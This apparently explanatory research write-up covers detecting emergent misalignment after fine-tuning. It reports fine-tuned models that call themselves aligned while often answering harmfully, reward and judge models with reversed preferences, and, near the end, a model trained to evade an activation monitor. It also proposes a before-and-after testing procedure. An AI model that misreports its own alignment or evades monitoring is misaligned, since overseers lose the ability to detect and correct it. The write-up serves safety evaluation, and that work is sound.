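An easier check would be to ask a fine-tuned model whether it is aligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tried this with six copies of Qwen2.5-32B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful data. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also asked 350 questions ten times each and counted how many questions got at least one harmful answer.

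| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security | 0% | 97% |
| Legal | 0% | 92% |

Three of the six models therefore always described themselves as aligned, though they often gave harmful answers. The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own replies. The model trained on financial advice recognised 99% of its very harmful replies. The one trained on insecure code recognised 14% of its very harmful replies but 97% of its harmless ones.

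A graded question worked better than the forced choice. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three models whose forced-choice answer was "aligned" gave self-ratings of 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A tester who compared ratings from before and after fine-tuning would have noticed the change, even though all three were still on the aligned side of the scale.

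A single pass through the questions would also make the insecure-code model look much safer than ten passes do. If every question had the same chance of drawing a harmful answer, a rate of 10% per answer would be enough for 65% of the questions to draw at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

### Where a hidden reversal would matter

If a chat model favours harmful replies only among texts it will never write, its users are unaffected for now. Later training might change that, because a hidden reversal could make harmful training faster, as with the rehearsal priming that Huang and colleagues found. Nobody seems to have tested this.

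The danger is more immediate when a model scores texts that others have written. Developers often have a chat model write several answers and use a reward model to choose one. Suppose 0.4% of the chat model's answers are harmful and it writes 16 per question, so the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.996¹⁶, or 6.2%. A reward model that always ranked harmful answers highest would raise the rate that users see from 0.4% to 6.2%, whereas a sound one would bring it close to zero. The real effect would be smaller, because a harmful answer has to outscore 15 others and even the reversed reward models sometimes preferred a harmless answer. Those models kept most of their accuracy on RewardBench 2, so a standard benchmark would have shown little sign of the reversal.

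Output tests depend on judge models, so if fine-tuning reversed a judge's preference, a model that became more harmful would appear to become safer. Weckauff and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models rated harmful replies as less harmful than GPT-4o mini did, and harmless replies as more harmful. This is weak evidence of a damaged judge, because unsure raters also give ratings closer to the middle of the scale.

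A filter's output is its label, so a test of its outputs should easily reveal a reversal, provided the test includes harmless texts. The WildGuard test on harmful requests alone could not have revealed one. Average accuracy can also hide a reversal on one type of text. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned security classifier still represented evidence of malicious code partway through the network, but later computation could suppress or even invert the effect of that evidence for some families of code. Testers should therefore report results for each family separately.

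### A before-and-after test

The following procedure would distinguish a hidden reversal from the changes that resemble one. It requires the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model.

1. **Write matched pairs.** Have one outside model write a harmful and a benign reply to each of several hundred prompts, in separate passes. Match the replies for length, tone and hedging. Cover at least 20 subjects.

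2. **Compute signed margins.** Score every pair under both models with identical prompts. Report the average margin and the share of pairs above zero, with 95% intervals calculated by resampling whole subjects. Also report the change for each pair, which is usually more precise because much of the effect of a pair's wording cancels.

3. **Apply a frozen probe and a refitted one.** Train a harm probe on the original model with separate prompts and run it unchanged on both models. Then fit a new one to the fine-tuned model with the same examples. Add a classifier that sees only the text as a baseline. If the fine-tuning used a probe as a training signal, use a different probe here.

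4. **Check the cut-off separately.** Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within half a point takes about 1,500 harmless prompts. With 100, the number used for recalibration in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, it would depend on a single prompt. An anonymous study described in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that cut-offs drifted less when developers updated a model that had already been through post-training than when they updated a base model.

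5. **Sample answers.** Put harmful and harmless requests to both models, at least ten times each, at the temperature that users will have. Use two judges, and measure coherence and task accuracy as well.

6. **Repeat the training.** Use at least three random seeds, plus a control run on harmless text in the same style. A second useful control trains the model on its own answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, this raised compliance much less than training on the datasets' original answers to the same questions, so most of the damage came from the content or format of the new answers.

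The table shows how to read the results, assuming the original model had a clearly negative margin and a probe AUROC well above 0.5.

| Margin after | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Sampled answers | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | High | High | Unchanged | No reversal |
| Positive | High | High | Unchanged | Preference reversed, but behaviour doesn't show it |
| Positive | High | High | More harmful | Preference reversed, and behaviour has changed too |
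| Negative | High | High | More harmful | Behaviour changed without a measured reversal |
| Either | Well below 0.5 | High | Either | Probe signal reversed, unless the probe measured something else |
| Either | About 0.5 | High | Either | Old direction no longer works, but the distinction survives |
| Either | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Either | Collapse, as far as this kind of probe can tell |

Real results will often fall between these rows. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code, while refitted probes scored 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. According to the paper, these two scores can't be used to work out how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from lost information.

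The probe results are least reliable when someone may have trained the model to evade monitoring. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites an experiment in which a model with a rank-1 adapter learned to alter its activations along the direction that a monitor read. Refitting the monitor on the model's ordinary activations didn't solve the problem, so a high score in step 3 isn't enough on its own to clear such a model.
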